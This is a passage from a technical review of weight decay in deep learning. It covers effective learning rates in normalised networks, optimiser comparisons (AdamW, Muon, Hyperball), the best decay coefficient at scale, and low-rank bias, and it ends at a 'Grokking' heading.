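The conjecture also explains why the error often drops sharply when the learning rate is cut and then slowly rises again. A tenfold cut immediately lowers the effective rate tenfold, because the weights have not yet changed length. The weights then shorten, and the effective rate rises until it is only $\sqrt{10}$ times lower than before the cut.

Li, Wang and Yu prove part of the conjecture. Their theorem needs several assumptions:

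- The loss of every training example is scale-invariant and smooth away from the origin.
- The minima of the training loss form a smooth, connected surface, and its points of length one form a bounded, closed set. The loss curves upwards in every direction that leaves the surface.
- Gradient noise can push the weights in every direction along the surface, except towards or away from the origin.
- Training starts where gradient descent without decay would lead to this surface.
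- The product $\eta\gamma$ tends to zero, while $\gamma$ stays bounded and $\eta$ is at most a constant multiple of $\gamma$.

Under these assumptions, and for any fixed $T > 0$, the distribution of the direction after

$$\frac{\ln\!\big(1+\frac{2\gamma}{\eta}(e^{2T}-1)\big)}{4\eta\gamma}$$

steps has a limit that depends only on $T$ and the starting point. As $T$ grows, this limit approaches one equilibrium distribution, whatever the start. For $\gamma = 0.05$ and $T = 3$, the formula gives about 4,200 steps at $\eta = 0.01$ and 53,000 at $\eta = 0.001$. The authors checked it on a normalised linear model with ten weights, whose minima of length one form a circle. Across 60 runs at each of three learning rates, the weights spread around the circle on the predicted timescale.

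The proof avoids exponential waiting times because it assumes that the minima form a connected surface, with no barriers to cross. Earlier work by Yi Wang and Zhiren Wang assumed isolated minima, in which case the fast stages are followed by an exponentially long stage of crossing between basins. Which assumption fits real networks better is partly an empirical question, and Li, Wang and Yu cite evidence that the low-loss regions of deep networks are connected.

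The restriction on $\eta$ is fairly mild, even though practical learning rates are often hundreds of times larger than $\gamma$. By scale invariance, it only requires that the weights don't start out much shorter than their balanced length. A more serious gap is that nobody knows how large $T$ has to be for a real network. When Li, Wang and Yu trained a 32-layer network on CIFAR-10 with $\eta = 0.8$ and $\gamma = 0.0005$, its accuracy and the length of its weights levelled off within 100 passes. But the longer they waited before a final cut in the learning rate, the higher the accuracy the network reached afterwards. So the length, which Li, Lyu and Arora treat as a sign of equilibrium once it settles, can settle well before the network has stopped changing in ways that affect its final accuracy.

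SGD without decay follows the same limiting process, only much more slowly. According to the theorem, $k$ steps with decay correspond to

$$\frac{e^{4\eta\gamma k}-1}{4\eta\gamma}$$

steps without it. At $\eta = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.0005$, 50,000 steps with decay do the work of 110 million steps without. This doesn't contradict the dependence of the temperature on $\gamma$. In the limit of small $\eta\gamma$ the noise no longer raises the loss and only moves the weights along the surface of minima. At practical values it does raise the loss, and Li, Lyu and Arora found that equilibria at smaller $\eta\gamma$ led to better test accuracy after the final cut.

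Weight decay can also destabilise a normalised network when there is too little noise. If the training loss is near zero, the gradients no longer lengthen the weights, so decay keeps shrinking their norm $r$ and the curvature grows as $1/r^2$ until a step overshoots. Li, Lyu and Arora trained a 32-layer network on 1,000 images with full gradients. It easily reached 100% training accuracy, but its loss then kept swinging between zero and high values.

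### Can a learning-rate schedule replace decay?

For plain SGD on a fully scale-invariant network, it can do so exactly. Let $\theta_t = (1-\eta\gamma)^t\phi_t$, so that $\phi_t$ has the same direction as $\theta_t$ and computes the same function. Substituting this into the weight-decay step and using the scaling of the gradient gives

$$\phi_{t+1} = \phi_t - \eta\,(1-\eta\gamma)^{-(2t+1)}\,g_t(\phi_t),$$

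where $g_t$ is the minibatch gradient. This is SGD without decay and with an exponentially growing learning rate, an equivalence that Li, Lyu and Arora credit to earlier work by Li and Arora. At $\eta\gamma = 0.0005$ the rate would have to grow about 22,000-fold in 10,000 steps, so decay is the more convenient way to run the same training.

Language models are not exactly scale-invariant, and most of them train with Adam or a newer optimiser. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining*, tested whether a learning-rate schedule can replace weight decay in these models. They trained a 124-million-weight Llama model using AdamW with $\gamma = 0.1$, then trained it again with no decay, adjusting only the learning rate so that $\eta/r$ followed the first run. The two loss curves differed by 0.0048 on average, less than the 0.011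 to 0.016 difference caused by changing the random seed alone. Without the adjustment, the run with no decay deviated substantially from the first.

They also explain why the benefit of decay often appears late in training. Decay keeps the weights short and the effective learning rate high, so the model learns faster but carries more noise, and its loss is higher at first. Once the schedule lowers the learning rate, the noise fades and the gain appears. Liu and colleagues lowered the final loss further by letting the weights grow faster near the end. They would not expect this to help if short weights were valuable in themselves.

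Several recent optimisers drop decay and fix the length of each weight matrix instead. Hyperball, from *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026), also fixes the size of the updates, so the user sets the turning angle directly. *HyperTransfer* (2026) shows that projecting the weights back to a fixed length is a form of decay whose coefficient changes from step to step. If a step turns the weights by a small angle $\alpha$, the projection shrinks them by a fraction of about $\alpha^2/2$. Weight decay shrinks them by a fraction of $\eta\gamma$, and setting the two equal gives the balance angle, $\alpha = \sqrt{2\eta\gamma}$. A fixed-length run therefore behaves like a run with decay that is at its balance from the first step. In line with this, *Hyperball May Not Be a Free Lunch* (2026) attributes the behaviour of these optimisers to a larger effective learning rate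 early in training.

Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Your LR Schedule May Not Be Principled*, compared training at fixed weight lengths with training under weight decay in a language model of 4.7 billion weights. Under a cosine schedule, the fixed-length run had a higher loss at first but a lower loss at the end. Under a schedule with a long constant phase, its loss was higher throughout. When they instead set the length of each block at every step to the length recorded in the decay run, the final losses differed by less than 0.0002. They then derived a schedule for fixed-length training in which the learning rate falls roughly as $1/\sqrt t$, which lowered the final loss by about 0.01 compared with cosine. A run with decay that followed the same effective learning rate had nearly the same loss curve, so the gain came from the schedule, not the fixed length.

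These results concern the training loss, and Liu and colleagues caution that networks with the same loss curves may still differ in their weights or in their performance on other tasks. In the larger model of Yu and colleagues, the run with weight decay and a cosine schedule and the run with fixed lengths and the new schedule ended with training losses within 0.002 of each other, but their evaluation losses differed by 0.025. The two runs did not have matched effective rates, so the gap doesn't refute the equivalence, but it shows that similar training losses don't guarantee similar evaluation losses.

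### Weights that keep their scale

The size of some weights in a normalised network still affects the output. In an image classifier, these are mainly the weights of the final layer, which usually has no normalisation after it. The learned gains matter less because a later normalisation layer often cancels their scale, though van Laarhoven notes that the gains feeding the last layer still have an effect. For transformers, Liu and colleagues list more exceptions, including the embedding and output layers, the gains of the normalisation layers, activation functions whose output doesn't scale in proportion to their input, and residual connections, which add a block's output to its input and so make the relative size of the two matter.

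The earlier results on the Gibbs distribution apply to these weights unchanged. Let $\psi$ stand for them and $\omega$ for the directions of all the scale-invariant blocks. Integrating out the lengths leaves

$$p_\infty(\omega,\psi) \;\propto\; e^{-\beta L_S(\omega,\psi)}\,e^{-\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\psi\|^2},$$

so under Langevin dynamics $\gamma$ influences the function only through $\psi$. This can matter for a classifier's final layer, which would otherwise keep growing under cross-entropy. In the experiments of Zhang and colleagues, though, applying decay to the final layer alone made hardly any difference to test accuracy. Nearly all the effect came from the layers whose size the network ignores.

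Exact scale invariance also doesn't explain why the effective learning rate is such a good guide in transformers. When Liu and colleagues froze the gains of the normalisation layers, the model became closer to scale-invariant, but the average difference between loss curves rose from 0.0052 to 0.0184. They suspect that the gains adapt during training to compensate for changes in the length of the weights, and they leave the mechanism open.

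## Does weight decay improve test performance in practice?

Networks trained with weight decay usually reach a lower test error than the same networks trained without it. But in a network with normalisation layers, decay raises the effective learning rate, so switching it off without adjusting the learning rate also changes the pace of training. The network without decay may then do worse only because its learning rate no longer suits it. A fair comparison requires tuning the learning rate separately with and without decay, and many published comparisons don't do this.

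Weight decay can lower the test loss by narrowing the generalisation gap, as a regulariser would, or by helping the optimiser reach a lower training loss. The bounds for the Gibbs distribution apply only to the gap. In experiments, decay mostly narrows the gap in image classifiers trained on each image hundreds of times, and mostly helps optimisation in language models trained on each text once.

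### Classifiers that memorise either way

Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues argued in 2016 that weight decay can't be the main reason why image classifiers generalise, because networks trained with it can still memorise their training data completely. According to D'Angelo and colleagues, Zhang's team found that it improved test accuracy on ImageNet by only about one to two points. *Investigating the Role of Weight Decay in Enhancing Nonconvex SGD* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2025) cites the same research as evidence that decay works, especially on large datasets. Both readings are fair, because a gain of one or two points is worth having in a classifier but explains little about why networks generalise at all.

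Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019) found that weight decay in image classification has most of its effect early in training and comparatively little near convergence, according to the summary in *Delayed Effects of Temporary Weight Decay in Muon Pretraining* (Arefin, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026). This is hard to reconcile with the view that decay is a penalty that selects among final solutions, since such a penalty should matter most at the end.

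D'Angelo and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on between 10,000 and 5 million images from an enlarged version of CIFAR-10. They kept the total amount of training fixed, which meant 500 passes over the smallest set and one over the largest. With 500 passes, weight decay didn't stop the network from reaching zero training error, but it still lowered the test error. With one pass, there was no gap between training and test error to narrow, and decay made training slightly faster and accuracy slightly better.

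### Why decay needs a large learning rate

D'Angelo and colleagues then asked whether the penalty explains the better test error. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 500 passes with $\gamma = 0.01$, starting from learning rates of 0.001, 0.1 and 0.25. After 250 passes they set the rate to 0.001 in every run. The three networks ended with the same training loss and weight norm, and so the same penalised loss, but only those that started with a large learning rate reached the best test error.

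This result also suggests that training had not reached the stationary distribution assumed in the Gibbs picture. The three runs had identical settings for the last 250 passes, yet their outcomes still depended on how they started.

Their explanation starts from the minibatch noise, which fades as the loss approaches zero. Decay keeps the weights from growing without bound and a large learning rate keeps them from settling, so the loss levels off above zero and the noise persists. They call this loss stabilisation. For a classifier with two classes, the gradient on one example is the derivative of its loss with respect to the network's output, times the gradient of that output with respect to the weights. If the first factor has about the same size $\sigma$ for every example, the noise is a random combination of output gradients with strength $\sigma$. They conjecture that the average of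 the network's outputs over the run then matches a stationary point of

$$L_S(\theta) + \frac{\gamma}{2}\|\theta\|^2 + \eta\,\sigma^2\,\|J(\theta)\|_F^2,$$

where $\|J\|_F^2$ is the squared length of the output gradient, averaged over the training examples. A network with a small $\|J\|_F$ changes its outputs little when its weights move a little. The third term is the one that should improve generalisation, and decay contributes to it by keeping $\sigma$ from vanishing.

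They tested this on Tiny ImageNet with a grid of nine learning rates and ten decay coefficients, including zero, and evaluated a running average of the weights. The lowest test errors lay along a curve where the product $\eta\gamma$ is constant. No point with $\gamma = 0$ can lie on such a curve, so no constant learning rate in the grid made up for the absence of decay. This is the best-controlled evidence that decay improves test error in image classifiers, though it doesn't rule out a more elaborate learning-rate schedule that would do the same. (They give the best product as about 0.005, but this is the largest product in the grid, and they also report that larger products do worse. The true optimum is probably smaller.)

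The evidence for the third term is weaker. As $\eta\gamma$ increased, the training loss and the noise scale $\sigma$ rose and $\|J\|_F$ fell steadily, as the conjecture predicts. But the test error fell and then rose, so a smaller $\|J\|_F$ isn't always better. When they finished training with a low learning rate instead of averaging the weights, the relation between the initial learning rate and $\|J\|_F$ reversed. They suspect that lowering the rate changes the noise and therefore the effective penalty.

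### A convergence and generalisation theory for SGD with decay

Sun and colleagues prove bounds on the training speed and generalisation of SGD with weight decay. Both results assume that the loss is $M$-smooth and that the minibatch noise has bounded variance. The generalisation result also assumes bounded gradients and $M \le 1$. The bounds depend on $s$, the largest absolute cosine of the angle between the weights and the gradient of the training loss at any point in training. They measure progress by the average size of the gradient over $k$ steps with learning rate $\eta = 1/\sqrt{k}$, and consider two strengths of decay.

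| | Weak decay, $\eta\gamma \le 1/(2k)$ | Strong decay, $\gamma = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Squared gradient of the training loss | $1/\sqrt{k}$ | $1/\big((1-s)\sqrt{k}\big)$ |
| Gradient of the population loss | $k^{-1/4} + \sqrt{k/N}$ | $(1-s)^{-1/2}\,k^{-1/4} + k^{1/4}/\sqrt{N}$ |
| The same, at the best number of steps | $N^{-1/6}$ | $(1-s)^{-1/4}\,N^{-1/4}$ |

All entries leave out constants. The first row gives no sign that decay speeds up training, since weak decay leaves the rate of plain SGD unchanged and strong decay makes the bound worse. The benefit appears in the other rows. With strong decay, the influence of a single training example grows more slowly with the number of steps, so the bound on the population gradient falls faster with $N$. For 50,000 images, $N^{-1/6}$ is about 0.17 and $N^{-1/4}$ is about 0.07.

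In the strong case, however, where $\gamma = 1$ and $M \le 1$, the decay is at least $M$, which is strong enough that it can leave a deep network with only the zero function, as in Farghly and Rebeschini's analysis. The theorem does not rule out this failure, because it bounds the population loss's gradient, which is zero in that case, and not the loss itself.

The bound for strong decay also becomes useless as training approaches a minimum of the penalised loss. At such a point $\nabla L_S = -\gamma\theta$, so the cosine between the gradient and the weights is $-1$, and $1-s$ shrinks towards zero as training gets closer. Sun and colleagues measured the cosine in three networks and found its absolute value far below 1 throughout. This is expected in networks with normalisation layers, because the gradient is perpendicular to most of the weights whatever the decay.

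Their experiments fall between the theorem's weak and strong cases. They trained a VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-100 and a ResNet-18 on ImageNet, with an initial learning rate of 0.1. They tried coefficients from 0.0005 to 0.05 on the two CIFAR tasks and from 0.000005 to 0.0005 on ImageNet. For the VGG-16, $\gamma = 0.001$ worked well. In the first 30 passes alone, this decay shrinks a weight that nothing else affects by a factor of about 3.2, whereas the weak case allows a factor of at most 1.6 over the whole run. The coefficient is also a thousand times smaller than in the strong case. At 0.05, a twentieth of the strong-case value, the VGG-16 failed to converge.

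The results agree with the theory in direction. More decay gave a higher training loss, and every coefficient below 0.05 gave a better test loss and test accuracy than no decay, so in these runs decay slowed optimisation and narrowed the gap between training and test performance. The same held for a sign-based variant of SGD. But Sun and colleagues used the same learning-rate schedule for every coefficient, so their experiments don't separate the effect of decay from that of a higher effective learning rate. The grid of D'Angelo and colleagues is better evidence for separating the two.

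### Language models: a lower training loss and stable arithmetic

A language model in pretraining usually sees each piece of text once, so its training loss is already close to its test loss. D'Angelo and colleagues trained GPT-2 models with 124 million weights on web text and found a generalisation gap close to zero even without decay. Decay still lowered the final training loss, which with AdamW at a learning rate of 0.0006 was lower at $\gamma = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.3$ than at zero. A similar improvement of about 0.02 had appeared in DeepMind's 2022 study of the Chinchilla models, but only after about 80% of training. The effect didn't depend on the details of AdamW, since an L2 penalty worked as well and SGD with momentum showed a similar gain.

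To test whether this was more than a change in learning rate, they trained a model without decay and adjusted its learning rate at every step so that the effective rate matched that of a run with decay. The whole loss curve then matched too. In these runs decay improved the test loss by improving optimisation, and a different learning-rate schedule could do the same. Liu and colleagues later repeated this experiment with measured errors.

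The match held only in 32-bit arithmetic. Developers usually train language models in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with the same range as 32-bit floats but only 7 bits for the fraction instead of 23. In bfloat16 the schedule-matched runs without decay diverged partway through. D'Angelo and colleagues then tested a context of 1,024 tokens and a learning rate of 0.001. Without decay, the runs for all three random seeds diverged late in training and never recovered, despite gradient clipping, while training in 32-bit arithmetic stayed stable. Lowering the learning rate to 0.0006 also prevented the divergence but slowed training. The best final loss in bfloat16 came from the higher rate with decay. So decay has a practical benefit that an equivalent schedule lacks, but that benefit is numerical stability, not generalisation.

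They claim that decay is never useful as an explicit regulariser, but in their conclusion they write "seldom", which is easier to defend. Their language-model experiments cover a single pass through the data, and the case for regularisation is stronger when a model sees its data repeatedly. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (Han, Bordt and colleagues, 2026) cites 2025 work by Kim and colleagues in which stronger decay improved the pretraining loss of models trained for several passes.

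### The best coefficient as models and datasets grow

Most published pretraining recipes use $\gamma = 0.1$. Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Power Lines*, asked how the best value changes with the size of the model, the dataset and the batch. Under AdamW, each update's contribution to the weights fades by a fraction $\eta\gamma$ per step, so the final weights are roughly an average of the updates from the last $1/(\eta\gamma)$ steps. As a fraction of a run with $k$ steps, this is

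$$\tau = \frac{1}{\eta\gamma k}.$$

They found the best $\tau$ for models trained at various ratios of tokens to weights. Up to a certain batch size, the best $\tau$ didn't depend on the batch size, so doubling the batch, which halves $k$ for the same data, should double $\gamma$. The best $\tau$ fell roughly as one over the square root of the ratio of tokens to weights. This relationship held for test runs that needed about a thousand times as much computation as some of the runs used to fit it.

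Han and colleagues pretrained Llama-2 and OLMo-2 models with AdamW, and their results support the same conclusion. At 20 tokens per weight, the validation loss was lowest at $\gamma = 0.5$ for Llama models of 0.5 and 1 billion weights, at 0.6 for an OLMo model of 1 billion and at 1.0 for a Llama model of 4 billion. At 140 tokens per weight, the OLMo model did best with 0.1, the smallest of the three values compared. At a fixed learning rate and batch size, Bergsma and colleagues' law predicts that seven times as much data lowers the best coefficient about 2.5-fold. The observed drop was larger, but the grid of coefficients was coarse.

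For a model with 610 million weights, Bergsma and colleagues compared tuning $\gamma$ at a fixed learning rate with tuning the learning rate at $\gamma = 0.1$. The table gives the validation loss.

| Batch size (sequences) | Neither tuned | Learning rate tuned | Decay tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 63 | 2.595 | 2.583 | 2.579 |
| 252 | 2.563 | 2.563 | 2.563 |
| 1,008 | 2.599 | 2.597 | 2.592 |
| 2,016 | 2.649 | 2.625 | 2.637 |
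| 8,064 | 2.923 | 2.923 | 2.891 |

Tuning the decay did better at six of the eight batch sizes tested, tied at one and did worse at one, and the differences were mostly below 0.01. At the best batch size, the default was already optimal. The comparison shows that $\gamma$ is convenient to adjust, partly because raising the learning rate too far makes training unstable. It doesn't show how much decay helps compared with no decay, because every run used some.

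Han and colleagues also measured a generalisation gap by evaluating the finished models on their own training text. For the OLMo model at 20 tokens per weight, the gap shrank steadily as decay increased. The validation loss was lowest at a decay coefficient of 0.6, so above that value the training loss must have risen by more than the gap fell. Decay acts as a regulariser here, but regularisation doesn't determine the best coefficient for pretraining.

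Han and colleagues then fine-tuned the pretrained models on twelve tasks, six of them reasoning tasks. Their main finding is that models pretrained with more decay generally learned these tasks better. On the reasoning tasks the best coefficient was 1.0 at 20 tokens per weight and 0.3 at 140. At 140 tokens per weight, the validation loss after pretraining was 2.609 for $\gamma = 0.1$, 2.621 for 0.3 and 2.706 for 1.0, yet the last two models did noticeably better after fine-tuning. The advantage persisted when they varied the learning rate in pretraining for the smaller OLMo setting, and the learning rate and batch size in fine-tuning, so the choice of these hyperparameters doesn't seem to explain it. Pretraining loss therefore doesn't fully measure what decay does for a language model.

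### Constant and early decay under Muon

Muon is a newer optimiser that makes the update to each weight matrix orthogonal, so that the update has the same size in every direction. Its theory resembles that of SGD. *Convergence Bound and Critical Batch Size of Muon Optimizer* (2025) proves that decay keeps the length of the weights bounded but leaves the rate of convergence unchanged. The results for both optimisers are upper bounds, so decay could still speed up training in practice.

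Arefin and colleagues trained transformers of four sizes with Muon, at about 20 tokens per weight and a learning rate of 0.01. They compared no decay, the best constant coefficient they tried, and much stronger decay ($\gamma$ of 0.2 or 0.3) that stopped after the first 10% of training. The table gives the final validation loss.

| Weights | No decay | Best constant decay | Decay in the first 10% |
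|---|---|---|---|
| 162 million | 3.3860 | 3.3768 ($\gamma = 0.05$) | 3.3710 |
| 405 million | 3.0537 | 3.0462 ($\gamma = 0.02$) | 3.0287 |
| 1.4 billion | 2.6754 | 2.6743 ($\gamma = 0.003$) | 2.6506 |
| 3.4 billion | 2.4832 | 2.4843 ($\gamma = 0.001$) | 2.4720 |

Constant decay helped the two smaller models by a little under 0.01 and did almost nothing for the larger ones. Early decay helped at every size. Timing matters more than amount, because the same window of decay starting at 60% of training made the final loss worse than no decay. This fits the 2019 result of Golatkar and colleagues, though it comes from a different kind of network and concerns the training process rather than the generalisation gap.

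The benefit of early decay also appears late in training. In the 1.4-billion-weight model, decay of 0.15 over the first 44% of training left the validation loss 0.26 higher than in the undecayed run when the decay ended. The decayed model overtook the undecayed one only after 73% of training, and its final validation loss was 0.0275 lower.

The gain from decay during the window comes mostly from the shorter weights it leaves. When the window closed, Arefin and colleagues took a run without decay and rescaled each weight matrix to its length in the run with decay, keeping its direction. Neither run used decay from then on. The rescaling recovered 96% of the gain for the 162-million-weight model and 91% for the 405-million-weight one. Shorter weights make each step larger relative to the weights for a long time afterwards. But larger relative steps aren't always better, since continuing with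 $\gamma = 0.1$ after the window kept them larger still and gave a smaller gain.

They then retuned the learning rate for the two smaller models, from 0.01 up to 0.04.

| Model and decay | Loss at $\eta = 0.01$ | Lowest loss after tuning $\eta$ | Best $\eta$ tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| 162 million, none | 3.3860 | 3.3089 | 0.04 |
| 162 million, constant | 3.3768 | 3.3066 | 0.04 |
| 162 million, early | 3.3710 | 3.2999 | 0.04 |
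| 405 million, none | 3.0537 | 3.0118 | 0.04 |
| 405 million, constant | 3.0462 | 3.0170 | 0.02 |
| 405 million, early | 3.0287 | 3.0019 | 0.02 |

For the smaller model, retuning the learning rate lowered the loss without decay by 0.077, about eight times the 0.009 that constant decay had gained at the original rate. After retuning, constant decay's advantage was only 0.002. For the larger model, constant decay was then worse than no decay by 0.005, although Arefin and colleagues seem not to have tried it at the learning rate of 0.04 that suited the run without decay. The advantage of early decay over no decay also shrank, to 0.009 and 0.010 for the two models.

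The sweep stopped at a learning rate of 0.04, so the best rate without decay may be higher. It also raised the learning rate of the embedding layer, which trains with AdamW and without decay. With the rates of the embedding and output layers fixed at 0.002 and the smaller model trained with Muon at 0.04, early decay was ahead by only 0.005. Differences this small are still measurable in matched runs. At the original learning rate, five seeds of the smaller model had final losses with a standard deviation of 0.003, and early decay improved the average by 0.017. But most of the other comparisons used one seed.

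For the 3.4-billion-weight model, average accuracy on five downstream tasks was 65.3% without decay, 65.7% with either constant coefficient tested, and between 66.0% and 66.9% with four versions of early decay. Constant decay thus raised accuracy slightly while also raising the validation loss, much as in the fine-tuning results of Han and colleagues. At 1.4 billion weights, early and constant decay gave about the same accuracy.

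Other experiments with Muon also find that the exact coefficient matters little.

- In *Muon Meets Mamba* (2026), which trains state-space models instead of transformers, coefficients of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.10 all gave losses within 0.002 of training without decay. The test used two seeds, and the learning rate came from runs without decay.
- *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size* (2026) reports validation losses of 3.268, 3.265 and 3.274 for coefficients of 0.01, 0.025 and 0.05.
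- *Muown* (2026) tuned the learning rate and the decay together on a grid for a model with 124 million weights. Muon did best with $\gamma = 0.1$ and a learning rate of 0.004. Muown, a variant that controls the length of each row of a weight matrix directly, did best at 0.006 and runs without any decay.

The *Muown* result suggests that decay under Muon mainly controls the length of the weights, since a method that controls the length in another way doesn't need decay. Early decay doesn't help under every optimiser. With AdamW, Arefin and colleagues found a gain for a model with 162 million weights but a loss for one version of the 405-million-weight model, where they had tried only strong decay.

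### Fixed weight lengths in place of decay

If only the length of the weights matters, an optimiser can hold it constant, as Hyperball does. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* reports that, for models with 1.2 billion weights, AdamW would have needed 20–30% more tokens to match the loss of Muon with Hyperball, and that this advantage grew with longer training. Muon with ordinary decay gained only about 10% over AdamW. The abstract describes the 20–30% as a gain over decay baselines, but it was measured against AdamW, so replacing decay under Muon accounts for only part of it.

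A second comparison in the paper did retune the learning rate, sweeping it at each training budget from 1 to 128 billion tokens for a 130-million-weight model. Hyperball had the lower validation loss at every budget. Extrapolated to unlimited data, the losses were 3.065 with Hyperball and 3.079 with weight decay. By the law of Bergsma and colleagues, the best decay coefficient falls as the budget grows, so this comparison is fair only if the coefficient was lowered too.

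Hyperball also makes the learning rate easier to transfer. Across small models of different depth and width, the best learning rate drifted by a factor of about 1.4 with Hyperball and by a factor of 2 to 4 with weight decay. This reduces tuning, which is useful, but it is a separate benefit from better test performance.

One public benchmark fixes the model and data and counts the training steps needed to reach a validation loss of about 3.28. On this benchmark, replacing weight decay with Hyperball cut AdamW's steps from 5,625 to 4,875, but tuned Muon needed 3,325 steps with either.

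*Hyperball May Not Be a Free Lunch* reaches the same target, apparently on the same benchmark, in 3,150 steps by giving Muon with Hyperball a learning rate that falls faster from the start. On this benchmark, then, changing the schedule saved more steps under Muon than replacing decay did. The paper also reports that schedules which sped up early training could leave the model behind ordinary Muon with decay later on, and it gives no direct evidence that Hyperball is consistently better over a whole run. Liu and colleagues reach a similar view. When they adjusted only the learning rate of Muon with decay to match the effective rate under Hyperball, the two loss curves differed by 0.0012 on average after an initial transient.

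## Does weight decay lead to simpler solutions?

Much of the benefit of weight decay in language models and normalised image classifiers comes from its effect on the size of the training steps. An older explanation is that, among the many functions that fit the training data, weight decay may pick a simple one, which is more likely to be right on new data. It has been proved that weight decay picks simple solutions in small linear networks, where simple means low rank, but the evidence for larger networks is mixed.

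### Two layers and the nuclear norm

Take a network with two weights and output $f = ab$, and fit it to the target 1:

$$\tfrac12(ab-1)^2 + \tfrac{\gamma}{2}(a^2+b^2).$$

Since $a^2+b^2 \ge 2|ab|$, with equality when the two weights have the same size, the smallest penalty for a given product $p = ab$ is $\gamma|p|$. The problem is then to minimise $\frac12(p-1)^2+\gamma|p|$. The solution is $p = 1-\gamma$ for $\gamma < 1$ and $p = 0$ for $\gamma \ge 1$. A single weight with the same decay would end at $1/(1+\gamma)$, which is never zero. The second layer turns a penalty on the square of the output into a penalty on its absolute value, which can set a connection to exactly zero.

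With matrices the output is $W_2W_1x$. The singular value decomposition splits the product $W_2W_1$ into separate channels, each with a strength given by its singular value. The rank is the number of channels with nonzero strength. The smallest decay penalty for a given product is $\gamma$ times the sum of its singular values, which is called its nuclear norm. If the inputs are uncorrelated with variance 1, the channels don't interact, and each behaves like $ab$. A channel that would have strength $s$ without decay ends at $s-\gamma$, or at zero if $s$ is at most $\gamma$. Decay therefore removes the weak channels and lowers the rank, whereas decay on a single matrix would shrink every channel by the same proportion without removing any.

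### Why a third layer makes the collapse sudden

With three weights, the smallest weight-decay penalty for a product $p = abc$ is $\frac{3\gamma}{2}|p|^{2/3}$. The slope of this penalty is infinite at zero, so small products are penalised heavily for their size. The table gives the product with the lowest penalised loss.

| Decay coefficient | One weight | Two weights | Three weights |
|---|---|---|---|
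| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 0.3 | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| 0.39 | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.51 |
| 0.4 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

The three-weight product falls smoothly to one half and then drops to zero at $\gamma \approx 0.397$. In training, the drop may not happen at exactly that point, because the nonzero solution remains a local minimum until $\gamma \approx 0.472$, where the product is one quarter. Zero is also a local minimum for every positive $\gamma$, because near the origin the loss depends only on the product of three small weights, while the penalty depends on their squares. Gradient descent that starts with small enough weights therefore shrinks them to zero, even with weak decay. This does not happen in the two-weight network when $\gamma$ is below 1, because its origin is then a saddle point.

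*Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks* (2025) states that weight decay on a product of $L$ matrices penalises the sum of the product's singular values, each raised to the power $2/L$. As $L$ grows, that sum approaches the number of nonzero singular values, so deeper linear networks have a stronger bias towards low rank. At $\gamma = 0.3$, channels of strength 3, 1, 0.5 and 0.2 become 2.7, 0.7, 0.2 and 0 with two matrices, and about 2.8, 0.65, 0 and 0 with three.

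### Rank in trained networks

Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, looked for the same bias in four nonlinear networks: an image classifier (VGG-16), an image generator, a speech recogniser and a small language model. Yunis measured effective rank, the entropy of a matrix's singular values after dividing them by their sum, which is low when a few of them dominate. The decay coefficients were 0, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 for the classifier, which was trained with SGD, and 0, 0.1, 1 and 10 for the others, which were trained with AdamW. Stronger decay lowered the effective rank in all four networks. Too much decay made the norm of the weights collapse, and the strength at which this happened differed between networks.

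The evidence for a link to test error is much weaker. Yunis writes that moderate decay can perform better than none and that networks of very low rank still generalise, but the supporting plots show training loss, and the thesis does not report test error for each decay strength. It also reports that networks trained without decay reach a lower rank on true labels than on random ones, so structure in the data lowers the rank too.

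Some of the fall in rank may be unrelated to which function the network learns. Random starting weights have full rank, and decay removes any part of them that the gradient doesn't renew. In the VGG-16 runs, with a learning rate of 0.1 and momentum of 0.9, a decay of 0.001 shrinks that part by a factor of about $e^{32}$ in the first 82 passes through the data. Without decay, that part remains. The classifier also uses batch normalisation, so the length of most of its weights doesn't affect its output, and the argument from the linear example doesn't carry over.

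Results for other networks are mixed. In regression networks, *Deep Neural Regression Collapse* (2026) found that the features lined up with the weights, which implies low-rank weights, at $\gamma = 0.001$ but not at 0.0001, 0.00001 or zero. Han and colleagues measured rank in the attention layers of their language models. Attention scores depend on the product of a query matrix and a key matrix, so the nuclear-norm argument applies to that product fairly directly. Its rank fell steadily with stronger decay, but was still close to full at the usual coefficient of 0.1 and had only halved at 1.0. The product of the value and projection matrices stayed close to full rank even at 1.0, although it too is a product of two decayed matrices. Han and colleagues suggest that low rank may be why models with more decay in pretraining learn new tasks better. But the matrices are near full rank at the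 usual coefficient, so low rank can't explain much about models trained with it.

### When small norm and low rank disagree

Noam Razin and Nadav Cohen argued in 2020 that norms may be unable to explain implicit regularisation, gradient descent's bias towards certain solutions even without a penalty. If so, showing that a network has small weights doesn't explain why it generalises. Yunis reads their result as compatible with a bias towards low rank.

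A two-by-two matrix shows that the two biases can conflict. Suppose the training data fix three entries and the network has to fill in the fourth:

$$\begin{pmatrix} x & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The singular values multiply to 1 for every $x$, and their sum, the nuclear norm, is $\sqrt{x^2+4}$. The nuclear norm is smallest at $x = 0$, where it equals 2. Both singular values are then 1, and the matrix is as far from rank one as it can be. At $x = 10$ the singular values are 10.1 and 0.1, so the matrix is nearly rank one, but the nuclear norm is 10.2. Weight decay in a two-layer linear network therefore favours $x = 0$, even though a large $x$ brings the matrix closer to rank one. Which is the better guess depends on where the matrix came from.

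There is also a practical form of the objection, since D'Angelo and colleagues' classifiers reached different test errors with the same weight norm.

### Grokking

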